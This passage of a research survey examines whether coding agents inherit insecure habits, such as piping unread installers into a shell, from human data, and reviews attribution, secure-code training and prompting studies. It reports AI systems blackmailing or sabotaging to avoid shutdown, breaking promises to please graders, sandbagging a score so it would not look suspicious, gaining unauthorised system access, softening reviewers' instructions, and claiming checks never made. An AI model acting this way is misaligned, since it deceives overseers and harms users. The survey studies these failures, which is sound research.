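*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a stronger design, called cross-tuning, to study human-like errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". The study fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. It repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set chance details such as the order of the training examples, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

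Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, the opposite of what would be expected if instruction data caused the biases. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably, but only the grouping by pretrained model was significantly better than chance. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the result does not show that pretraining data caused the difference in biases.

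To test coding agents, researchers would start with two models that differ in how often they run scripts without reading them first, then give each base model the other's post-training. The swap would include reinforcement learning, which Itzhak and colleagues did not cover. If the habit followed the post-training, that would be evidence against inheritance from pretraining. The habit could still have come from human examples used in fine-tuning, so the researchers would need to filter those too.

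### Frequency in the corpus and in the output

Inheritance also predicts that models will choose an unsafe option more often when it is more common in their training data. Researchers could take many pairs of safe and unsafe alternatives, measure the unsafe share of each pair in the corpus (c) and in the model's output (m), and fit

log(m / (1 − m)) = a + b × log(c / (1 − c))

If a is 0 and b is 1, the model reproduces the proportions in its training data. If a is below 0, the model is consistently safer than that data, as it might be after post-training. A value of b near 0 would count against inheritance, because the model's choices would depend little on how common each option was in the data.

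A positive b would be weaker evidence for inheritance, since people and models may both favor a command because it is short. Comparing models trained on corpora with different proportions of the same command would avoid this problem.

The counting requires an open corpus. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool built on 10 million snippets from The Stack v2, a public code collection used to train the model StarCoder2. The tool finds the snippets most similar to a given fragment of code, even if the variable names differ. The researchers caution that a match does not show that a model memorised the snippet.

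### Tracing an output to its training examples

Data attribution, which looks for the training examples that most affected an output, avoids retraining. Influence functions calculate each example's effect as

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the output, and L measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how changing each model parameter would change the error on z. If the gradients for z and q point the same way, training on z probably made q more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, and its inverse adjusts the score for this.

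The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion, so researchers have to approximate it. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* does this for code models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models' developers had not published the training data, so the researchers estimated the Hessian from a sample of The Stack v2. That estimate was good enough to detect unusual prompts, but not to trace a habit to its source.

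Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether attribution finds the right examples in cases where retraining without certain text had shown that the text mattered. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it, but for reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did. A keyword search reached 100% on reflexives. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, though many of the others were indirectly relevant.

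Attribution may work especially badly for common habits. If thousands of files contain the same unsafe command, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though the model learned the habit from the whole group. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness. The researchers checked their scores by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, which would not have been feasible at a larger scale. Low scores for individual human examples are therefore poor evidence against inheritance. It would be better evidence if the habit stayed unchanged after removing the whole group of top-ranked human examples and retraining.

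Recent work has applied attribution to insecure code, mostly to explain an effect other than inheritance, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of such answers with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model (chance is 50%). Attribution can thus detect an effect of insecure training code, though it worked much better for the Mistral model.

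Reddy and colleagues also greatly reduced the computation needed for attribution by leaving out the Hessian, using a small model and calculating gradients for only its last four blocks of layers. Computing the gradients for 939,343 post-training examples took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. At that speed, a billion examples of similar length would take about 45 days on the same hardware. A large laboratory could manage that, so accuracy is probably the bigger obstacle.

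Methods that trace a single output back to training data tend to favour examples that merely look like that output. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead scored examples by their effect on a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a concept such as "evil". They tested the method partly on fine-tuning data that was half insecure code, and removing the top-scoring examples before retraining made the model's answers less malicious. Wendlinger and colleagues found a similar direction for secure code, so researchers could use it to look for training examples that made a model's code less secure.

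The most successful attempt to trace insecure code back to training data involved deliberate sabotage. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) hid malicious examples, usually 20 at a time, among 80,000 clean files and fine-tuned a code-completion model on the combined set. Starting from one malicious completion, their system searches for similar code and uses a language model to identify which files contain the same unsafe logic. It missed at most 3% of the planted examples, and when the researchers removed the ones it found, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time. If the flaw were an ordinary habit, the system would return every file with that flaw, including those that had no effect on the model.

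Attribution results also depend on the model and the method. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most influential examples differed between models trained on the same data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the method that supports the conclusion they want. Researchers should therefore choose the method before seeing the results and confirm the main findings by retraining.

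### Changing the guide, the harness and the stakes

The remaining tests leave the model unchanged, so they cost much less and work on commercial agents. To test whether an agent is imitating its context, researchers could give it three versions of a project. The first has a guide with instructions to pipe a script into the shell, the second has a guide with instructions to download the script and compare its checksum, and the third has no guide and only names the tool it needs. If the agent pipes the script only when the guide includes that step, that is evidence against an inherited habit. If it also does so without a guide, the habit came from somewhere else, though not necessarily from human examples.

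A harness test should change one feature at a time, such as the standing instructions or the preview of each command, because whole products differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. It should also record both the commands the model proposes and those that run. If a model proposes the piped command equally often in every harness but only some harnesses run it, the harness explains why damage occurs but not why the model proposes the command. If the model's proposals change greatly with the instructions, that is evidence against a fixed habit in the weights.

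*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published design for testing the acceptable-risk explanation. This benchmark ran 13 models on 716 tasks in isolated project folders and judged them by what they did to the files and data. In some tasks, the request was reasonable but a README or configuration file showed that carrying it out would be dangerous. Resetting a database, for instance, is routine on a development machine but can be disastrous on a live one. Even the best model had a harmful violation rate above 54%, but every task contained some danger, so this is not the rate in everyday work.

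To test whether agents adapt to the stakes, researchers could run each task twice, changing only whether the machine is described as a disposable container or a company's live server. An agent that ran unread scripts only in the container would be responding to risk, which would be evidence against an inherited habit of never checking. But people also take more care with live servers, so the agent could have learned from them when to be careful. Researchers would need to know what people do in the same two situations to tell whether the agent inherited its caution from them.

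### A matched trial of people and agents

A matched trial would give developers and agents the same projects, requests and network access, and log every file they opened, page they visited and command they ran. Shan's provenance study is a good template because it fixed the projects, outcomes and analysis in advance and scored agents from logs. The developers would have to work without AI assistants, because otherwise the trial would partly compare agents with agents.

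Researchers can tell from logs whether a person or agent opened an installer before running it, visited a package's registry page, looked up a version or verified a signature. But logs don't record a developer noticing a misspelt name at a glance, or a model recognising one without looking anything up. Some projects should therefore contain a harmless trap, such as a misspelt package, so that researchers can tell from the result whether the person or agent noticed it.

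If developers and agents skipped checks at similar overall rates, that would be weak evidence of inheritance, because they can skip checks for different reasons. Comparing the rates for each check would be more informative. If developers usually look into an unfamiliar download address but rarely look up a version, agents that learned from them should show the same pattern. An unrelated pattern would count against inheritance.

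Researchers could measure how many checks developers leave out of their writing by asking the same developers to write a setup guide after the task and counting how many of their logged checks appear in it. If agents' behaviour matched the guides better than the logs, that would suggest the missing checks had affected what the agents learned.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Rare behaviour takes many trials to compare. Suppose one group checks 1% of the time and the other 3%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, which correspond to the constants 0.842 and 1.96. With an average rate of 2%, the number of trials in each group is

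n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97)]² / (0.03 − 0.01)²

The two terms in the brackets are 0.388 and 0.166. The square of their sum is about 0.307, and dividing by 0.0004 gives about 770 trials per group. Shan ran 360 trials with each of the two hosted models in the main study, too few to reliably detect a difference of that size between them.

Recruiting 770 developers would be expensive. A study could instead focus on checks that people make more often, since distinguishing a 30% rate from a 50% rate takes only about 93 trials per group.

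The formula assumes that trials are independent, but ten runs on one project tend to give similar results. If each project has k trials and the correlation between them is r, the required number of trials rises by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × r

With 770 trials spread over 10 projects and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 76 × 0.05 = 4.8, so the trials would provide only about as much information as 160 independent ones. Giving both groups the same projects recovers much of this loss, unless the gap between the groups also varies by project. In Shan's study, two of the six projects accounted for all nine trials in which an agent opened a provenance signal first, so more projects would have been more useful than more runs. The same applies to people who each complete several tasks.

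### Missed steps and scanners that disagree

An automatic detector can also distort the rates. The one that Kozak and colleagues used flagged 228 steps as insecure, or 1.83%, but found only 11 of the 18 insecure steps in their hand-labelled sample. Dividing by the share it found corrects for the steps it missed:

1.83% ÷ (11 / 18) = 1.83% ÷ 0.611 ≈ 3.0%

With only 18 insecure steps, that share is itself uncertain. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% range for a proportion, gives

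[0.611 + 1.96² / 36 ± 1.96 × √(0.611 × 0.389 / 18 + 1.96² / (4 × 18²))] / (1 + 1.96² / 18)

= (0.718 ± 0.249) / 1.213, or 0.386 to 0.797

Dividing 1.83% by these limits gives a true rate between about 2.3% and 4.7%. This range reflects only the uncertainty about missed steps in that sample. False alarms elsewhere would lower the estimate, and 11 correct flags are too few to rule them out. A more lenient definition of an insecure step would also lower the rate toward 1.83%, because most of the missed steps were ambiguous.

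In a matched trial, the detector would also have to work equally well on agents and people. If it caught 61% of agents' insecure steps and 80% of people's, a true rate of 3% in both groups would appear as 1.8% for agents and 2.4% for people. Reviewers who don't know which group produced each log should therefore label a sample from both.

Tools that scan finished code have similar problems. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* used three static scanners, including Bandit and Semgrep, to identify prompts designed to produce insecure code. The scanners' performance varied between models, and in several cases they rated harmless prompts as more suspicious than malicious ones. *LLMVul* (2026) combined three static analysers to label AI-written C and C++ functions and had human raters validate the labels. Experiments that filter training data also need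 to use different tools for filtering and scoring, which Improta and colleagues did not do.

### Test awareness and unperformed checks

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a container with no network access and a password like `benchmark_pass` is a strong clue that it is in one. It might become more careful because it expects someone to grade it, or less careful because nothing real is at stake, so researchers can't assume whether a test overstates or understates its usual care. They can reduce the problem by removing the clues, and run some trials with the clues left in to see whether they change the agent's behaviour. The problem is worst when researchers tell an agent that a machine is valuable, because the agent may not believe them.

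An agent may act differently in a container even if it doesn't suspect it is being tested. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) notes that test environments differ from live ones in tools, network connections and permissions. For example, if an agent cannot reach a package registry, the test cannot show whether it would have looked a package up.

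Agents can also claim checks they never made, so researchers should count a final message such as "I verified the signature" only if the log contains the command and its result. Shan planned to compare such claims with the logs but has not yet published the comparison. In 998 trials, the agent reported that the software was not installed after running an installation command. Most of these reports were probably accurate, because most of the installation commands failed. Logs therefore need to record both whether each command ran and whether it succeeded, or researchers may mistake a true report for a false one.

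## Whether training can make agents write securely and check

If post-training can remove an insecure habit, it matters less whether the habit came from people. Researchers have used post-training to make models write somewhat safer code. Getting an agent to read a script before running it is a different problem, because someone else wrote the script and the check usually doesn't show in the code the agent produces.

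### How post-training could change a habit

Consider a model that builds database queries by joining strings. Developers could fine-tune it to imitate programs that use parameterised queries. For a request x and a secure program made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This makes each token of the secure program more likely, given the request and the tokens before it. Few of the program's tokens relate to security, so most of the training goes into other parts of the program. The training also includes no examples of what the model should avoid.

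Preference training instead gives the model a safe and a flawed answer to the same request. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, reduces

−log σ(β × [log(p(safe) / p₀(safe)) − log(p(flawed) / p₀(flawed))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, β sets how strongly the method reacts to the difference, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula only compares the two answers, training can satisfy it by making both less likely, as long as the flawed one's probability falls further. This is one way such training could damage a model's ability to write working code.

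Reinforcement learning can teach a model a safe solution that nobody showed it, but the model has to produce one occasionally for the reward to reinforce. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several programs for the same request and a scoring system grades them. Training then makes programs that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

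### A reward for working code alone

Suppose an agent can either pipe an installer straight into the shell or read it first, and it scores 1 if the project works at the end and 0 if not. If every run succeeds, every run gets the average score of 1, so training doesn't change how often the agent reads installers.

Now suppose the agent has a limited number of steps and reading uses some of them, so that 80% of hasty runs finish but only 78% of careful ones. Careful runs then score slightly worse on average, so training makes them rarer. If developers also subtract 0.01 from the score for each extra step to save time, and reading takes three steps, careful runs lose another 0.03.

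| Reward | Average score, running at once | Average score, reading first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a working project | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Also −0.01 for each extra step | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Also −1 for running a harmful script, found in 10% of tasks | 0.70 | 0.74 |

These numbers are invented. The last row assumes that reading catches nine harmful scripts in ten, so the careful agent loses only 0.01 to them. In general, reading first pays if

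p × c × L > cost of reading

where p is the share of tasks with a harmful script, c is the share of those scripts that reading catches, and L is the penalty for running one. In the example reading costs 0.05, so with a penalty of 1 at least 5.6% of the tasks would need a harmful script. If none has one, no penalty is large enough to make reading worthwhile. Developers who add a security penalty to ordinary setup tasks will therefore teach the agent nothing about checking, because nothing in those tasks ever triggers the penalty. Real packages are malicious far less often than one time in twenty, so the training tasks would have to exaggerate the danger or the penalty, and either might make the agent too suspicious of ordinary software.

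The cost of care may be smaller than in the example, since Kozak and colleagues found no sign that insecure shortcuts helped agents finish.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) illustrates the problem of a penalty that never applies. It scores Python programs by

R = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security

where the first term comes from running tests and the second falls when Bandit, the static analysis tool, reports a problem. A program with a perfect score for function and 0.5 for security would get 0.8, and a flawless one would get 1. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged none of the programs, so all of them scored 1 for security. Adding the same 0.4 to every program's score cannot make training prefer one program to another.

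### What secure-code training has achieved

Work on this began with small collections of good examples. SVEN, which He and Vechev published in 2023, was trained on selected GitHub commits. They and two co-authors later added security examples to instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports that this method, SafeCoder, brought six models to about 90% secure code across 60 test scenarios, roughly 30 points more than instruction tuning without the security examples. The models kept their scores on general tests, including the programming test HumanEval.

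A later comparison was much less favourable. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models before and after training with SafeCoder; ProSec, a preference method from 2024; and their own reinforcement learning method, SecCoderX. They averaged the results over two security benchmarks in five programming languages. In the table, "insecure" is the percentage of programs that the benchmarks did not rate as secure, and "function" is the average score out of 100 for doing what the task required.

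| Training | CodeLlama 7B: insecure | function | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B: insecure | function | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: insecure | function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 56.0 | 39.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| SafeCoder | 50.0 | 30.9 | 55.6 | 37.7 | 56.3 | 40.4 |
| ProSec | 53.5 | 20.7 | 56.9 | 23.5 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| SecCoderX | 51.0 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 56.3 |

SafeCoder and ProSec lowered every model's function score, by between 8.5 and 28.8 points. They reduced insecure code on one benchmark, CyberSecEval, but security scores fell on the other, CWEval. On CWEval, programs rated secure passed most of their unit tests on average and did much better than the rest. This suggests that broken programs were less likely to be rated secure, so a model that writes more broken code may look less secure there even if it introduces no new flaws.

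The loss of function seems to conflict with the original SafeCoder results, but the two studies measured function differently. The original study checked general ability on separate tests, while Wu and colleagues scored function on the security tasks. With CodeLlama, SafeCoder raised the score on a stricter version of HumanEval from 26.0% to 34.9% while function on the security tasks fell. General programming tests can therefore miss a loss of function in the kind of code the training targeted. Wu and colleagues were also comparing rival methods with their own, and they tested two Qwen models that were not in the original study.

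### How SecCoderX rewards secure code

Wu and colleagues built tasks likely to lead to mistakes, so that the penalty would sometimes apply. They took code with known vulnerabilities from public collections and had Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest what kinds of project might contain it. Gemini then wrote programming tasks likely to produce the same flaw in those projects. The result was 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of weakness.

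During training, a second model with 8 billion parameters judges whether each program contains the flaw that its task was designed to provoke. The reward is

r = f + v + ℓ + v × ℓ × (1 + s)

where f is 1 if the answer has the right format, and v is 2 if the judge finds the program secure and 0 otherwise. The term ℓ compares the program's length with that of the model's answer before training. It is 1 for anything from about 30% shorter to 50% longer, −0.5 for somewhat shorter programs, and −2 for the rest. Finally, s measures how closely the program's structure matches the earlier answer, from 0 to 1.

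A secure program of similar length with s = 0.8 gets 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. An insecure program of the same length gets 2. A nearly empty program contains no flaws, but it gets 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the model cannot do well by deleting the risky part. The reward is calculated without running the code, on the assumption that a program resembling the earlier answer will work about as well.

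Training modestly increased the share of secure programs, by 5.0 to 7.8 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 11–16%. Close to half of the programs were still insecure after training. Functionality held up less well on CWEval, which runs unit tests, than in the averages, falling by 2.6 points for the smaller Qwen model and 4.1 for the larger one. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so a language model scored functionality.

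Still, the experiment separates the effect of security feedback from that of more training, which Li and colleagues could not do when they fine-tuned models on repaired C and C++ code. When Wu and colleagues left the security term out of the reward for the larger Qwen model, the share of secure programs fell by 6.0 points, almost to its starting level. Leaving out the length term lowered it by nearly as much (5.7 points), so the model needed both terms.

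Wu and colleagues conclude that the models already had secure-coding knowledge and that the reward led them to use it. That fits the finding that models write safer code when a prompt reminds them about security. But the judge had been trained on thousands of labelled vulnerabilities, so the models may also have learned something new from its scores.

On four test collections, the judge caught 81% of vulnerable programs on average, but 41% of its alarms were false. A model trained with such a judge will partly learn how to avoid alarms. A single score for a whole program also doesn't identify the lines that earned it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) proposes having a teacher model pick out the tokens that implement a safeguard, such as the placeholder in a parameterised query, and giving each a fixed bonus. Vulnerable programs lose points based on the number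 and severity of their flaws.

### Training an agent to look first

These methods scored programs that a model had written. None of them trained an agent to open a package, read a script or look up a version. A model could get full marks on every SecCoderX task and still pipe an installer into the shell without reading it, so the results are almost no evidence about whether training can make agents routinely check what they use.

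Training an agent to check would need a reward based on the log of its commands. Developers could reward the act of checking, for example with a bonus whenever the agent opens an installer before running it. That is easy to score, but an agent could earn the bonus by opening the file and ignoring its contents. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem in reviews of finished work. When AI systems start other agents to review their work, they sometimes give them instructions that make the review much less critical. The author tentatively attributes this to a learned tendency to play down problems. This is one researcher's experience and doesn't establish how often it happens, but it shows how an agent could perform a check without learning much from it.

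The alternative is to plant harmful packages in some of the tasks and penalise the agent only if it runs one. Inspecting a package then helps the agent avoid the penalty only if it acts on what it finds. However, the agent may learn to avoid only the kinds of danger that developers thought to plant. Current agents catch most misspelt package names but miss many untrusted download sources, and more training on misspelt names might not help them catch those sources.

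### Whether a norm carries over to new situations

AI developers face the same difficulty with any behaviour they want a model to show outside its training tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines this difficulty in a far more dramatic kind of failure. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it still did these things.

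The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 invented scenarios much like the tests. In every one, the assistant declined to misbehave. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to such scenarios, using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but the best version of the second reduced misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

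A much smaller training set looked nothing like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice rather than acting itself. About 3 million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model behaved better in a broader automated audit than the models trained on those scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

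Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action. The comparison between 15% and 3% supports this fairly well, because the scenarios were similar and the gap persisted when the data sets had the same number of examples. The advice conversations differed from the other data in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reasons.

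None of these experiments involved software checks. If the lesson does apply to them, training agents on explanations of why they should inspect an installer (it runs with the user's permissions, and its author may not be who the guide suggests) might work better than training them on thousands of logs in which an agent opens `setup.py`. There is good reason to doubt this inference. A model that has learned to reason about moral choices will probably recognise that a chance to blackmail someone is one, but an agent halfway through installing a project may not notice that it has a choice to make.

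The study's explanation for the misconduct is also relevant to inheritance. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the models acted as agents, they fell back on pretraining, where they had learned that an AI in a dramatic story behaves as it does in science fiction. Two results support this. Misconduct was more common when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, and it became rarer after training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs.

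Something similar could happen with insecure habits. A model might learn in post-training to answer security questions carefully, yet still use the installation commands from human tutorials when working in a terminal. If so, making safety training look more like agents' actual work would be part of the remedy. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their training chats made the model improve slightly faster on the misconduct tests, even though it never needed the tools.

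It is less clear whether such lessons would survive training that rewards finished tasks. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed to prevent harm. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward it.

Others at Anthropic are more pessimistic about transfer. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement about Anthropic's models doesn't concern software checks either, but it suggests that a checking habit trained on Python packages might not extend to browser extensions or build scripts.

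*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised post-training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations designed to expose the failure, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours.

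The two views are compatible, because a model can become less deceptive on an unfamiliar test of deception without changing in other respects. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and benchmarks could also measure skipped checks, since researchers can count them from logs. Their results make it more likely that training could teach agents to make a specific check in many different projects. They provide less evidence about whether an agent that learned to read installers would also start to verify signatures.

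### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also have created some of the habits that developers now want to remove. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes models care more about what the grader (the automated process that scores their work) will reward than about what users or developers want. The grader usually rewards what users and developers want, so a model's ordinary behaviour does not reveal which one it is following.

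The researchers took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and a company leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both sets described only these preferences and never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

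Both copies then took a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The difference between the copies shows how much the grader's supposed preference matters:

grader gap = rate of broken promises if the grader rewards finishing − rate if the grader rewards honesty

The gap was 16 points (40% − 24%) for an early version of o3 and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

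The researchers also tested three neutral choices of coding style. One was whether to catch errors and continue or let the program stop, which is about as close as the study comes to a cautious coding habit. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and company leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

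All the versions came from the same pretrained model, so their pretraining data cannot explain the difference between early and late ones. The study is good evidence that rewards can change what a model's behaviour depends on, because the grader's influence clearly grew between the early and late versions. It is weaker evidence that rewards make the behaviour itself worse. Before the researchers added any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, but the early version also broke its promise considerably more than 40% of the time.

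No test in the study measured whether the model inspected a package or script. But if coding agents have learned to please graders in the same way, some of their carelessness may come from rewards rather than from habits inherited from people. The two could also combine, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already tries, and a model trained on many setup guides will try the piped command early and often.

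Grader-pleasing also limits what a reward for checking can achieve. An agent might learn that checks earn points in certain tasks, and then check only when it thinks someone is scoring its log. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change a model's beliefs about what earns a reward without changing its aims.

AI developers have reported related behaviour in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card released with Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Another system card describes a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

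Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) deals with reckless actions more directly. During security tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic attributes this partly to poor containment and partly to the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, which it had described in earlier system cards. An agent that puts finishing the task above avoiding harm might well skip a check too. However, the models were running without their usual security safeguards, and breaking into a system is far more serious than leaving a script unread.

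## Whether instructions and automatic checks make agents verify

Nobody has yet shown that training makes agents inspect what they install, and most users can't retrain an agent anyway. They can ask it to check, or use software that checks automatically. The software runs its checks every time, whereas an agent may not act on a request, but a request can cover any danger, including those the software's developers didn't anticipate.

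### Reminders and feedback

Kozak and colleagues tried three ways to correct the insecure steps they had found in setup tasks. They put a security reminder in the agent's opening instructions, put one just before the insecure step, or told the agent why the step was insecure and how to fix it. They then ran their automatic detector on the agent's new version of the step.

| Model | Reminder at the start | Reminder just before the step | Specific feedback |
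|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 61.8% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.7% | 62.3% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.8% | 48.6% | 64.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.2% | 52.2% | 54.8% |
| Average | 64.5% | 65.0% | 70.1% |

GPT-4.1 raises the averages a good deal, although it had only 21 insecure steps to correct. Without it, the reminders corrected about 57% of insecure steps and feedback corrected about 64%.

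These figures probably overstate the benefit. Models' outputs vary, so some steps would have been secure on a second try even without a reminder, and the experiment had no control group to measure this. The detector also generated the feedback and graded the result, so an agent could succeed by satisfying the detector without becoming safer. In real use, feedback would depend on the detector, which misses about 39% of insecure steps, so even a 70% success rate would correct only about 43% of all insecure steps.

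### Prompts that name the danger

A general reminder leaves the agent to work out what to check. Bagmar and Saraf tested more specific instructions on two dangers that agents usually missed: an untrusted download source hidden in a project's dependency list, and a package version with a known vulnerability. They ran each of three OpenAI models in Codex five times per instruction.

| Instruction | Caught the hidden source | Caught the vulnerable version |
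|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any source other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

A different instruction, to check every version against known vulnerabilities, led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to refuse the vulnerable package in all ten runs, compared with two of ten without it. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that a prompt activates only the reasoning described in it.

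The results mostly support this, but the general instruction to be careful helped with sources even though it named no danger. Agents may find a strange web address more suspicious than an old version number. The version instruction was also tested on a different model, in a different harness and with only one vulnerable version, which the model may have known about. When Wang and colleagues told models to avoid vulnerable versions while writing code, it made almost no difference.

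Sonnet installed a malicious package from an untrusted source in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a security review, Sonnet identified the problem every time, but the package's code had already run.

### Whether agents remember a fix

Users could avoid repeating such requests if agents learned from their mistakes. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRECEPT*. They gave agents Python tasks, showed them the security tests their code had failed, and let them fix it. Later, they gave the agents another task that invited the same type of flaw.

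The agents fixed the code 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they then wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, about as often as agents that had never seen the first task (27.5%). The table shows the rates when the second task came straight after the fix.

| What the agent had to go on | Variant of the fixed problem | Different problem, same type of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix | 36.7% | 18.3% |
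| A fix in an earlier session | 35.6% | 21.7% |
| A fix earlier in the same session | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| Its own note about the fix | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Agents can save notes for later sessions, but none did unless the researchers asked them to. Nearly half of the notes they wrote on request described the specific functions or fields they had fixed rather than a general lesson. The notes clearly helped with variants of the same problem. Their smaller benefit on different problems could be due to chance.

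Published advice did not help much either. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a list of 218 secure-coding principles. Giving agents the whole list lowered the rate of flaws from 27.5% to 24.2%, and giving them only the relevant principles lowered it to 23.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. Restating the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand lowered the rate to 16.7%, a statistically significant change.

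The PRECEPT system automates this rewriting. It runs an agent on training tasks and identifies whether each failure happened because no principle covered the case, the agent didn't open the right document, the principle was too vague, or the agent applied it too strictly. It then rewrites the principle to state when it applies, what to check and what to keep allowing, and keeps the change only if new runs show an improvement. In one case, the agent's code checked where a website would redirect a visitor but accepted `//evil.com`, which a browser treats as another site. PRECEPT then made the principle's check more precise.

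With the finished library of principles, the agents repeated a type of flaw in 11.5% of attempts. On new kinds of problems, the share of working programs that were secure rose from about 80% to at least 97%.

The library made no measurable difference in real projects. Codex's working code was secure in 13.5% of cases without guidance and 13.0% with a library developed on similar projects. The real-project tasks took a median of 108 tool calls, compared with 9 for the short problems, and many required knowledge of how the project handled security. In 30 tasks where the agent's code worked but was insecure, the agent never opened the library's documents in 10 tasks and returned to them after starting to edit in only 4. Written guidance, like a reminder, still depends on the agent deciding to use it.

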